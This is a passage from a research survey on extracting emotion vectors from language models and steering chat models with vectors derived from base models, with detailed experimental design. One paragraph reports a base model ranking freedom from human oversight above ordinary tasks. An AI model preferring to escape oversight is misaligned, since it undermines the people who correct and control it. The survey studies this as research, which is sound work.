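Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their vectors from about two-thirds of the way through Claude, because layers near that depth represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming words. In Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, the equivalent is layer 31. Hollowell compared the arrangement of the emotions at every layer with the arrangement at layer 31. The similarity was about 0.9 up to layer 21, rose between layers 22 and 26, and stayed at 0.999 from layer 27 to layer 34, so the choice of layer within that last range hardly affects the arrangement.

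The choice of layer matters more in smaller models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the point two-thirds of the way through falls between layers 17 and 18. In the base model, moving from layer 17 to layer 18 raised the correlation with arousal from 0.50 to 0.66, about as much as switching from the 2B model at layer 17 to the 27B model.

No single depth works for all models. Jeong recommends the middle layer, but the supporting test covered only four layers of SmolLM2. Average similarity was lowest (0.36) halfway through the model and above 0.9 a quarter of the way through and at the end. Van der Ben and colleagues found opposite patterns in their two chat models. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation with valence peaked around layers 13 to 16 of 42 and, with stories from Apertus, had fallen to near zero by layer 18. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero for the first half of the 32 layers and passed 0.6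 at layer 21. The two-thirds rule would suit Apertus but would miss the peak in Gemma-4-E4B.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports instead that emotions are easiest to tell apart at the final layer. This result is based on the accuracy of a trained classifier, which can be high even when the vectors for different emotions point in broadly similar directions. Jeong's similarity score penalises this, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The final layer is a poor choice for the suppression experiment in any case, because a vector added there acts almost directly on the choice of words and bypasses the later layers, where post-training might have blocked the emotion.

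Khan and colleagues chose their layers by testing the vectors on human-written text not used to make them. For each layer, they measured how well each vector detected its own emotion in further GoEmotions comments and in a second collection, EmpatheticDialogues. They averaged the results over neighbouring layers, took the lower score of the two collections and gave extra weight to the emotions with the lowest scores. They ended up with layer 14 of 24 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model and layer 18 of 36 in the 3-billion-parameter one.

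Even a careful choice of this kind identifies the best layer for detecting an emotion, which may not be the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) argues this from experiments on models that also process images and sound. In those experiments, each steered layer received a vector extracted at that layer. This is a sensible precaution, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the valence direction often changed from layer to layer even where the overall arrangement of emotions stayed similar. The safest course is to save vectors at every layer, shortlist a few layers using held-out text, and choose between them by steering the base model. Choosing the layer that works best in the chat model would make suppression look weaker than it is.

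### Whether to clean the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues reported that their main findings also held with raw vectors, and cleaning changed little in Gemma 2 27B. With cleaning, the correlation with valence at layer 31 rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the correlation with arousal from 0.62 to 0.67.

Cleaning mattered much more in the Qwen2.5 chat models. Khan and colleagues measured the chance that a vector gives a higher score to a text with its emotion than to a text with another emotion, where guessing would give 0.5. Cleaning raised the average across all layers from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one. At the layers they selected, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, so cleaning removed only one direction, and any threshold between 30% and 70% would have had the same effect.

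They then steered the same chat models with a valence vector, made by subtracting the average of four negative emotions from the average of four positive ones, and measured how strongly each model favoured the label "positive" over "negative" for a tweet. At a relative strength of 0.05, the cleaned vector moved this preference by 0.39 in the smaller model and 1.21 in the larger. The raw vector moved it by 0.11 and 0.28, less than the most effective of 50 random directions. A researcher who had tried only the raw vector could have concluded that the model did not respond to valence at all. However, labelling a tweet is very different from expressing a feeling.

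Cleaning did not help when Khan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict sentiment from the emotion scores. On tweets, the smaller model's raw scores gave 88.7% accuracy and its cleaned scores gave 88.0%. A classifier can learn to discount an irrelevant direction that all the scores share, but steering adds the whole vector, including the irrelevant part. That would explain why cleaning matters more for steering.

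Cleaning can also remove useful directions. The neutral texts for Gemma were dialogues with an AI, so their main components may include directions that distinguish different ways of talking as an assistant. If those directions affect how an assistant talks about itself, removing them could weaken the effect being studied. Steering with both the cleaned and uncleaned vectors takes little extra work.

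### Checks before steering

One way to check the vectors is to run the model on a large collection of other documents and look at the passages where each vector is most active. Hollowell did this for base Gemma with 47,274 documents. The passages mostly fit the emotion, although a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". For 53% of the vectors, the single most active token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the emotion vectors did better than chance. Reviewers should judge whole passages, preferably without knowing which came from an emotion vector and which from a random direction.

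As a harder check, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, including one from a user whose dog had died that morning. Just before Claude's reply, the vectors' activations generally matched the emotion each message implied. The activations also shifted when only a number in the message changed, such as when a user's reported dose of Tylenol went from safe to dangerous.

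Base Gemma failed this check under strict scoring, as the intended emotion did not score highest in any of Hollowell's 12 scenarios. Some vectors scored high on every scenario. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the scenarios, the intended emotion was among the top 15 of 171 in all 12. But Hollowell introduced this correction only after seeing the failure, and treats the improved result as merely suggestive. Hollowell also measured at the end of the user's message, where the match had been weaker in Claude as well. A new test should set the scoring method in advance and measure at the colon after "Assistant", as Sofroniew and colleagues did in Claude's base model. This check is the most relevant one for the steering experiment because the vector has to represent the emotion at the point where the assistant begins to respond.

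The quickest way to check a vector is to see which words it promotes. Soligo and colleagues converted Gemma's residual stream into word scores, and the same conversion works on a vector. Claude's "sad" vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely". In base Gemma 2 27B, "sad" promoted "loneliness", "depression" and "sadness", while "guilty" promoted "guilt" followed by unrelated fragments from several languages. Hollowell had Claude grade the top five tokens for 12 emotions in each of the six Gemma 2 models. A vector counted as on-theme if at least two of its five tokens were related to emotion. Between seven and eleven of the 12 vectors passed in each model, including ten in base 27B.

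A vector that fails the word check may still be useful. In the 27B models, the median emotion's own word stayed outside the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens until layer 23, although the emotions were already arranged sensibly in earlier layers. The check also tests only words, not who expresses the feeling, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a vector is useful.

All of these checks are observational, and Hollowell did not steer Gemma with the vectors. Before using a vector on the chat model, a researcher should therefore add it to the base model and see whether the text becomes sadder, angrier or more exuberant as intended. If the vector has no such effect in the base model, its failure in the chat model would not be evidence about post-training.

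## Checking that base-derived vectors work in the chat model

A vector that makes the base model's text sadder can fail in the chat model even if post-training suppressed nothing. The direction may have rotated, as in the earlier two-number example, or the chat model may represent sadness at a different layer, so the researcher adds the vector too early or too late. The later layers may also respond less to the direction in all text, including stories about other people.

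Before the main experiment, the researcher can compare the base-derived vector with one derived from the chat model, use the base-derived vector to detect emotion in the chat model's activations, and then add it to those activations and measure the effect.

### Comparing the two vectors

The comparison requires a vector for the same emotion from each model, extracted with identical texts, layers and settings. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is meaningful here because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two residual streams begin with the same coordinates. Unrelated models have no coordinates in common. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared emotion vectors from Ministral-3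 and Qwen3-VL, two models that process both text and images. They found cosines close to 0, although the emotions were related to each other in similar ways in both models.

Let b be the base-derived vector and c the chat-derived one, both shrunk to length 1, and let ρ be their cosine. Adding b at strength s moves the state by

sρ along c and s√(1 − ρ²) at right angles to c.

To get the full push along c, the researcher has to divide the strength by ρ.

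| Cosine | Push along c | Sideways push | Strength needed for the full push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.50 |

In the earlier two-number example, the base model began to write sad answers at a score of about 4, and the residual stream had an average length of 10. Suppose the chat model has the same threshold along its own sadness direction. Steering it with its own vector then takes a relative strength of 0.4. A base-derived vector at a cosine of 0.9 to that direction takes 0.44, and the part of the added vector perpendicular to the direction has a length of 1.9. At a cosine of 0.4, the required relative strength is 1.0, so the added vector is as long as the residual stream, and its perpendicular part has a length of 9.2. The text may well become incoherent before it becomes sad, and if it does become sad, the extra strength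 required will look like the effect of suppression.

The cosine between the base-derived and chat-derived vectors will not be exactly 1 even if post-training left the direction unchanged, because both vectors are estimated from a limited number of texts. To measure this effect, the researcher can split the texts in half and derive a vector from each half in the same model. Suppose the two vectors have a cosine of 0.8 in each model. If post-training changed nothing, a base-derived vector from one half and a chat-derived vector from the other should also have a cosine of about 0.8. If their cosine is only 0.72, the true cosine between the base and chat directions is about 0.72/0.8 = 0.9.

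Cosines can also be misleadingly high if both vectors contain the same irrelevant component, such as the dominant direction that Khan and colleagues removed from their Qwen vectors. Such a component makes the vectors similar whatever the emotion. As a control, the base-derived sad vector should be more similar to the chat-derived sad vector than to the chat-derived angry or happy one.

However, a vector may still work even if its cosine is low. Xing and colleagues derived vectors for six emotions from stories and from images, using three vision-language models with about eight billion parameters each. Within the same model, the text-derived and image-derived vectors for an emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. They then added the vectors at a relative strength of 0.5 while the model processed pictures of faces, and measured how likely the model was to name each emotion. In Qwen3-VL, the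 image-derived vectors raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered the log-probability of the other emotions by 1.43. The text-derived vectors had similar effects, while random vectors of the same length had almost none.

By the calculation above, a cosine of 0.2 should leave only a fifth of the push, but this assumes that the later layers respond to a single direction for each emotion. These models evidently respond to more than one. A low cosine between base-derived and chat-derived vectors is therefore a reason to run the steering test before abandoning the vector. The analogy is limited because both sets of vectors acted on the same later layers, whereas post-training may have changed the layers that process a base-derived vector. Naming the emotion on a face is also a different task from expressing one.

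### Emotion vectors in twelve small models

Jeong compared emotion vectors from the base and chat versions of six small models. For each version, Jeong calculated the distance between every pair of its 21 emotion vectors, which gives 210 distances, and then correlated the base version's distances with the chat version's. A high correlation means that emotions that are close together in one version are also close together in the other. Jeong did not take the cosine between the base and chat vectors. Jeong also recorded the layer at which each model separated the emotions best.

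| Model | Correlation between base and chat | Best layer in base and chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 | 13 of 32 in both |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 | 15 of 28 in both |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 | Within one layer, of 32 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 | 13 and 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 | 11 of 28 in both |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.190 | 9 and 15 of 26 |

Jeong suggests that post-training reorganises emotion representations mainly in models where they are still immature, as in the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. This hypothesis is based on Gemma alone, and Gemma is hard to measure. In its base model, even unrelated neutral sentences produced activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, and the calculations became unstable from about layer 12 onward. Gemma's emotion vectors correlated poorly with those of every other model, but Jeong treats these low correlations as unreliable rather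 than as evidence that Gemma represents emotion differently.

The five high correlations do not show that a base-derived vector will work in the chat model, because rotating the whole set of vectors leaves the measure unchanged. Suppose the sad vector is (1, 0) and the angry vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If post-training rotates both by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their cosine is still 0.6. The correlation would be perfect even though the old and new sad vectors have a cosine of 0.

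Another of Jeong's results illustrates this with real models. The chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.919, about the same as the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2. But the residual stream has 3,072 numbers in the smaller Llama and 4,096 in the larger one, so a researcher can't even add a vector from one to the other.

In five of the six pairs, the chat model's best layer was within two layers of the base model's, so adding a base-derived vector at the layer it came from is a sensible starting point. In the sixth pair, Gemma 3 1B, this would put the vector six layers before the chat model's best layer.

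### Reading the chat model's activations

The next check is whether the base-derived vector can detect its emotion in the chat model. The researcher runs the chat model on new texts with known emotions and scores each text by projecting the residual stream onto the vector. For a sadness vector, accuracy is how often a sad text scores higher than one that isn't sad. The chat-derived vector's accuracy on the same texts provides a benchmark. The test should include both plain text and conversations in the chat template, because the vector has to work at the point where the assistant begins its answer.

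A vector can pass this check and still have no effect when added. In the two-number example with the rotated direction, adding the old vector changed nothing that the later layers read as sadness. But sad texts might still differ from other texts along the old vector, in which case it would detect sadness perfectly.

Sofroniew and colleagues used readings of this kind in the opposite direction, from chat to base. They assume that the vectors keep their meaning, citing their own results and the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report Anthropic published with the model), which they say also found stable representations. The similar emotional profiles of the base and chat versions fit this assumption but don't prove it, because a vector that had lost part of its meaning could still give correlated readings.

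Their readings for individual activities are more informative. They measured how active the "hostile" vector was while each version processed descriptions of things it might be asked to do. The value was 0.032 in the base model and 0.029 in the chat model for helping someone stalk an ex-partner, and 0.012 and 0.011 for being free from human oversight. The preferences changed far more than the readings. The base model ranked freedom from oversight slightly above proofreading, while the chat model ranked it near the bottom. One would expect this if post-training kept the emotion representation and changed how the model uses it, although changes unrelated to emotion could also have altered the preference.

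The team compared the base and chat models' emotional readings just before the assistant's answer and found that the differences grew towards the later layers. They think the later layers reflect the tone of the planned answer, which post-training is more likely to alter. Agreement at one layer therefore does not guarantee agreement at another, and a researcher who plans to steer at a late layer should check the readings there as well.

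### Steering across base and chat models

Only steering can show whether the chat model still responds to the vector. For emotions, the main evidence is the earlier experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues used chat-derived vectors to shift the preferences of Claude's base model. They found a correlation of 0.87, but it does not depend on the size of the effects. It could have been just as high if every vector had been half as effective in the base model as in the chat model. The result supports the idea that the directions keep their meaning, but it does not show whether both models respond equally to the same steering strength, which a test of suppression has to establish.

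*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* studies a more general good–bad direction and also suggests that models inherit such representations from pretraining. The researchers trained language models in an emotionally neutral maze and derived vectors from rewarded and punished runs. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotions. The paper presents evidence that the underlying representation already existed in the base model and that training used it. Hollowell, summarising the study, describes the direction as partly present in models that have had only pretraining.

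Researchers have also moved vectors for properties other than emotion from base models to chat models. As described earlier, Du and colleagues succeeded with truth vectors but mostly failed with refusal vectors.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained the vectors by rewarding correct answers while keeping the model's weights fixed, rather than by averaging activations. They then moved a full set of vectors, one per layer, between the base and chat versions of the same model. The results below show the improvement from the transferred vectors as a fraction of the improvement from the receiving model's own trained vectors, so a value of 1 would mean that both worked equally well.

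| Model | Base-derived vectors in the chat model | Chat-derived vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

In all three models, vectors transferred better from base to chat than from chat to base, which is encouraging because the emotion experiment depends on base-to-chat transfer. Still, the larger Qwen chat model got little more than half of the possible improvement from transferred vectors, so a researcher who treated them as equivalent to the model's own vectors would greatly underestimate what steering could do.

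Some of this transfer may also come from the vector promoting particular words, rather than from a shared representation of reasoning. In a separate test on a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B, the team found that the vector for the last layer mainly made answers start with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. An emotion vector could similarly transfer by promoting a few sad words, which is one more reason to avoid the last layer. The team also gave the Llama chat model the same template as the base model, so the figure of 0.74 may not hold in the chat model's usual format.

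Chat-derived vectors can also work well in base models. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied vectors for simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They derived each vector from a chat model as it followed a written instruction, then added it to the base model with no instruction in the prompt. In three base models, accuracy was almost as high as when the same vectors were added to their chat versions. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

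The chat-derived vectors generally steered the base models better than the base models' own instruction vectors did, so a base model may respond well to a direction even when its own activations give a poor estimate of it. Similarly, a base-derived emotion vector may be weak because the texts or layer were poorly chosen, not because the model represents the emotion weakly.

Davidson and colleagues also give an example of a representation that moved between layers. They took their vectors from attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. The heads that mattered most for instructions tended to be in earlier layers in the chat models than in the base models. They added all vectors about a third of the way through each model, and at that depth the Llama 3.1 8B base model responded poorly even to its own instruction vectors. They think the layer was wrong for that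 model. A failure at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a vector does not work.

### A steering check for emotions

The steering check should use text in which post-training is unlikely to have suppressed emotion. If the researcher adds the base-derived sad vector and asks the assistant how it feels, a calm answer could mean either that the vector doesn't work in the chat model or that post-training stopped the assistant from expressing sadness. Asking for a short story, or starting the answer with "He feels", avoids much of this ambiguity because chat models readily describe sadness in other people.

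The researcher should use the same prompts and strengths to test the base-derived vector in both models, and the chat-derived vector and random vectors of the same length in the chat model. Suppose that, at a relative strength of 0.2, the base-derived vector produces sad stories 60% of the time in the base model and 55% in the chat model, while in the chat model the chat-derived vector produces them 58% of the time and random vectors 3%. The base-derived vector then works almost as well in the chat model as the chat model's own. If it produces sad stories only 10% of the time in the chat model and the other rates stay the same, the vector has not transferred, and a failure to make the assistant sound sad would not be evidence for or against suppression. If the base-derived and chat-derived vectors both have low rates in the chat model, that model probably responds less to sadness vectors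 in general, and the researcher has to account for that when comparing the strengths the two models need.

Unsteered stories are the baseline for all four conditions. The chat-derived vector is also a check on the procedure, since a vector should at least work in the model it came from. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), adding vectors from a model's own activations across ten of its layers produced the intended emotion in 91% of new test cases, without any instruction to be emotional.

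If the base-derived vector fails while the chat-derived one works, the researcher should next try other layers. Hollowell proposes a similar test for the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which would add the layer 31 vectors before, within and after layers 22 to 26, where the arrangement of the emotions settles. Vectors from several base layers are also worth trying. Sinii and colleagues found that when a vector is added at one layer, its effect on later layers quickly becomes almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers. They studied reasoning vectors, but their result is a reason not to assume that a vector from one layer can replace a vector from another.

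If no layer works, the researcher can test for a rotation by converting the vector into the chat model's coordinates. Xing and colleagues did this between models with different architectures. They recorded both models' activations on the same ordinary photographs, fitted a transformation between the two sets without using emotion labels, and applied it to the emotion vectors. Converting the vectors between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL raised their average cosine with the receiving model's own vectors from near 0 to 0.47, and the converted vectors could steer the receiving model. A transformation fitted on photographs of neutral faces raised the average to 0.70.

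The same method should be easier to apply between a base model and its chat version, because they start from the same weights. The researcher would run both models on neutral text, fit the transformation and convert the base-derived sad vector. If the converted vector makes the chat model's stories sad and the original does not, post-training has probably rotated the direction. The neutral text should contain no emotional passages. Otherwise, the transformation might reproduce the chat-derived vector, and its success would not show that the chat model had inherited anything from the base model.

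### Which versions of the experiment exist

There appears to be no published study that adds base-derived emotion vectors to the chat model trained from that base and measures the assistant's emotional expression. Researchers have run the neighbouring experiments:

| Source of the vector | Model steered | Emotion vectors | Vectors for other properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Same base model | Small models (Jeong) | Reasoning, instructions |
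| Chat | Same chat model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues), small models (Jeong) | Truth, refusal, reasoning, instructions |
| Chat | Its base model | Claude Sonnet 4.5, effect on preferences only | Reasoning, instructions |
| Base | Its chat model | No known study | Truth, refusal, reasoning |

Gemma 2 27B is a good candidate for the missing experiment. The base-derived vectors are public, and Google has released the chat version, which shares the base model's architecture and pretraining. When Hollowell published the vectors, he listed two remaining experiments: steering the base model with them, and deriving vectors from the chat version to measure how far the directions had moved. His later paper also derived vectors from Gemma 2 chat models, which can be used for the comparison, but the steering remains to be done.

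Hollowell did not predict a clear result. The consistent shift between Claude's base and chat models suggests to him that the directions change little, while the amplified distress in the Gemma chat model shows that post-training can change emotional behaviour a great deal. Both could be true of the same model, since behaviour can change even if the directions don't. So far, most of the evidence on how steering affects an assistant's emotional expression, disclaimers and coherence comes from chat models steered with their own vectors, so it doesn't show whether vectors from the base model would have the same effects.

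## Adding the vector and measuring restored expression

Once a base-derived vector has passed these checks, the researcher adds it to the chat model while the model answers questions, raising the strength step by step. At one token and one layer, the addition is

h′ = h + s × N × v.

Here h is the state before steering, v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, N is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer, and s is the relative strength. The product s × N is the raw coefficient, and many papers give only that number.

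Raw coefficients mean little outside the model they came from. Suppose three models have average lengths of 2, 12 and 50 at the chosen layer:

| Average length of the residual stream | Raw coefficient at a relative strength of 0.05 | Relative strength of a raw coefficient of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

With a coefficient of 2.5, the added vector is small relative to the state in the third model but longer than the state in the first. Published coefficients vary accordingly. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), emotion steering worked best with coefficients of 20 to 40 in Qwen-3-4B and 8 to 10 in Olmo-3-7B-Thinking. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* used a coefficient of 50 in three chat models and raised their emotion scores by 17–21% on average, without making the text repetitive or incoherent. Readers can't tell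 which of these interventions was strongest without knowing the length of each model's residual stream.

Some papers scale the vector in other ways. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* multiplies a vector of length 1 by eight times the root mean square of the numbers in the state. For a state with d numbers, that is a relative strength of 8/√d, or about 0.14 in Llama 3.2 3B, where d is 3,072. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) multiply the full difference between emotional and other text by a number such as 0.15, without first shrinking it to length 1. The result could be a large or a small fraction of the residual stream.

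### Where to add it

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a vector added at one layer is still mostly present at the next, and vectors added at every layer accumulate. Jeong applied small strengths, from 0.005 to 0.05, at every layer. In a 28-layer model, a strength of 0.05 at each layer adds up to 1.4 if the vectors all point the same way and the scale stays constant.

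Full differences build up faster. Suppose sad text shifts the state by 1 at the first layer, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, because each layer adds 1. Adding all three shifts moves the state by a total of 1 at the first layer, 1 + 2 = 3 at the second and 3 + 3 = 6 at the third, which is twice the natural shift there. Real layers also change what they receive, so the true figure will differ. Diallo and colleagues, who steer every layer, warn that the effect of their multiplier depends strongly on how many layers they steer.

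Steering one layer is a better starting point for a test of suppression than steering several, because the dose is easier to state and to match between the base and chat models. If this has no effect, the researcher can steer several layers, provided they are the same in both models.

It also matters which tokens the vector is added to. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's states mostly represent the user's emotion during the user's message and the assistant's emotion during the reply. They wrote eight prompts in which the two emotions should differ, such as one from a user who has just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant" correlated at 0.87 with readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Adding a sad vector throughout the user's message may therefore make the model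 treat the user as sad and respond with sympathy. Adding it only from the colon onward makes this less likely.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* steers only the last token of the input. That state can still influence later words, but the vector is not added again, so the effect might fade in a long answer. Diallo and colleagues steer at every generated token, which sustains the emotion but also disturbs the choice of every word. A sensible main condition is to steer from the colon to the end of the answer, with a smaller run at the colon alone to test whether continuous steering is necessary.

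### The full comparison

A complete test for one emotion crosses four things: the model (base or chat), the vector (base-derived, chat-derived or random), the format (plain text or chat template) and the strength. With relative strengths of −0.1, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, there are

2 × 3 × 2 × 7 = 84

steered conditions, plus an unsteered one for each model in each format, making 88. At 400 answers per condition, the number that made a gap of 4.5 percentage points clear in the baseline example, that comes to 35,200 answers for sadness alone. A pilot with 50 answers per condition needs 4,400 and shows which strengths deserve the full number.

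Most of these conditions serve to rule out other explanations for the main result:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Base-derived vector in the base model and in the templated chat model | The two models need different strengths |
| Base-derived and chat-derived vectors in the chat model | The base-derived vector lost some of its effect in the transfer |
| Emotion vector and random vectors | The effect depends on the emotion's direction, not on any disturbance of that size |
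| Chat template and plain text in the chat model | The template contributes to the restraint |

Within each model, all the vectors must have the same length after scaling. To compare models, the researcher scales by each model's own N and also records the raw coefficient. If N is 10 in the base model and 12 in the chat model, a relative strength of 0.2 adds a vector of length 2 in the base model and 2.4 in the chat model. That difference in length alone could cause a small difference in response.

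One random vector is not enough, since some random directions have sizeable effects by chance. In the earlier test by Khan and colleagues, the most effective of 50 random directions beat the uncleaned valence vector. Twenty random vectors with 20 answers each would still total 400 answers and would show how much the effects of random directions vary. Whoever scores the answers should see them in shuffled order, without knowing which vector or strength produced each one.

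### Eleven models and their own vectors

The broadest evidence on whether steering makes answers more emotional comes from Dong, Jin and colleagues' *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors* (2025). They argue that language models can naturally express emotion and that alignment with human values has suppressed this ability. Steering did make answers more emotional in their experiment, but they did not compare matched pairs of base and chat models, so the results can't show that post-training suppressed anything.

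The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 500 questions, 100 each for joy, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Each model answered every question twice, once neutrally and once in the required emotion. At every layer, the researchers averaged the states over the answer's tokens and subtracted the neutral average from the emotional one to get a vector. They added these vectors at all layers, at one or two times their original size.

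Most of their results use what they call the "base" vector, which is the average of the five emotion vectors, computed separately for each model. The name does not mean that the vector comes from a base model. Ten of the eleven models in the main tests are chat models. The eleventh, "gemma-7b", has the name of Google's base version, and its unsteered answers often missed the question, as one would expect of a base model.

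Of the 400 test questions, 150 were neutral, such as "Is there a form I need to fill out?", and 250 came from the 500 used to make the vectors. Because of this overlap, the emotion scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new questions.

Four measures describe the answers. A classifier labelled each one emotional, neutral or emotionless. GPT-4o-mini rated six emotions from 0 to 100, and the emotion score is calculated by dividing each rating by 100, squaring it and adding the results. An answer rated 80 for anger, 60 for disgust and 0 for the other four gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.0, which Dong and colleagues regard as strong emotion. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the answer touched on the topic of the question. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a lower value normally means more fluent text.

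Each cell below gives the result without steering, with the average vector, and with twice the average vector:

| Model | Share labelled emotional | Emotion score | Share on topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33, 0.85, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.92, 1.65 | 0.93, 0.61, 0.32 | 3.8, 5.3, 2.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.53, 0.74, 0.95 | 0.36, 0.83, 1.62 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.68 | 3.6, 4.2, 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.28, 0.86, 1.90 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 | 5.2, 5.4, 5.7 |
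| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.51, 0.65, 0.96 | 0.33, 0.61, 1.21 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.79 | 5.4, 6.4, 10.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.56, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.37, 0.52, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.81 | 5.5, 5.8, 6.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.44, 0.92, 0.85 | 0.27, 1.20, 1.68 | 0.61, 0.67, 0.46 | 20.2, 7.5, 1.6 |

Adding the vector at its natural size raised the emotion score in all eleven models, and nine of them stayed on topic in at least 90% of answers. Doubling the vector raised the score further, but every model then stayed on topic in fewer than 87% of answers. For most of these models, the useful strengths are therefore around one times the vector and below two.

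Llama 3.1 is the exception among the chat models. Its emotion score quadrupled at the first step, but the share of answers on topic fell from 0.93 to 0.61, then to 0.32 at the second step. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how effectively the extraction worked in that model. Even the lowest strength they tried was too high for it, and adding half the vector might have produced emotional answers that still addressed the question.

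Low perplexity can hide this failure. Llama 3.1's perplexity was lowest, at 2.5, when two thirds of its answers were off topic, and Gemma's fell to 1.6. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a very low perplexity can be a warning sign, and perplexity alone is not enough to check a steered answer.

The two measures of emotion also disagree. When the vector was added to Qwen2.5 with a multiplier of one, GPT-4o-mini's score for the model tripled, but the classifier labelled fewer of its answers emotional than before. A study that used only one of these measures would have reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen2.5 from a study that used only the other.

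Gemma's emotion score at one times the vector is 1.20, higher than any chat model's. If this is indeed the base version of Gemma, its higher score is consistent with suppression in the other models. But the vectors differ in length between models, and the other ten models come from different families, so the comparison is very weak evidence without a score for Gemma's own chat version.

Dong and colleagues also steered four chat models with the vectors for single emotions and had a classifier estimate how strongly each answer expressed the intended emotion. In Llama 2 7B, the average for anger rose from 21% to 46% with the vector and 98% with twice the vector. Sadness rose less, from 24% to 35% and then 76%. At four times the vector, joy fell back to 34% because the text had become repetitive. MiniCPM reached its peak only at four times the vector. The researchers explain that MiniCPM follows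 instructions poorly, so it had not answered very emotionally when they made the vectors, and the vectors were therefore short compared with its activations. Setting the steering strength relative to the size of each model's activations, rather than as a multiple of the vector, would have largely removed this problem.

### Whose emotion it is

Dong and colleagues print three pairs of unsteered and steered answers. In two pairs, the unsteered answer includes a disclaimer and the steered one does not. When they asked how it felt to taste spoiled food at a party, the unsteered model replied that, as a large language model, it had no taste buds. With the disgust vector added, the model wrote, "I swear, my stomach just dropped!"

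The second question was how the model felt on learning of the loss of a close friend. Without steering, the model answered that a language model doesn't have personal experiences or emotions like humans do. With the sadness vector, its answer began, "I'm so sorry for your loss." This answer dropped the disclaimer, but it comforted the user as if the friend had been theirs. The third question was when a store closes. With the average vector, the model gave the closing time and then invented a relieved customer who had been worried about arriving too late.

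A classifier would probably label all three steered answers emotional. Only the first expresses emotion as the speaker's own, and it describes a speaker with a stomach. The question assumed that the model had been to a party, and the model answered as if it had. Steering may have restored the assistant's ability to express disgust, or it may have replaced the assistant with an imaginary human. Questions that fit an AI, such as "How do you feel about this conversation?", avoid much of this problem because the model can answer them without inventing a body or a past.

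The scorer has to record who has the emotion in each answer, because counting every sad answer can reverse a result. Suppose a base model expresses its own sadness in 5% of answers and the chat model does so in 1%. With the sad vector added, a classifier labels 40 of the chat model's 100 answers sad, which seems to be eight times the base model's rate. But when the researcher reads those 40 answers, 26 express sympathy for the user, 10 describe a sad character, and 4 express sadness in the assistant's own voice. The chat model has recovered most of the sadness it lost, but its rate is still below the base model's.

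A vector that applied to only one speaker would help. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were almost the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vectors for the other party's emotion were nearly orthogonal to these. Both kinds reappeared when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither kind is specific to the assistant.

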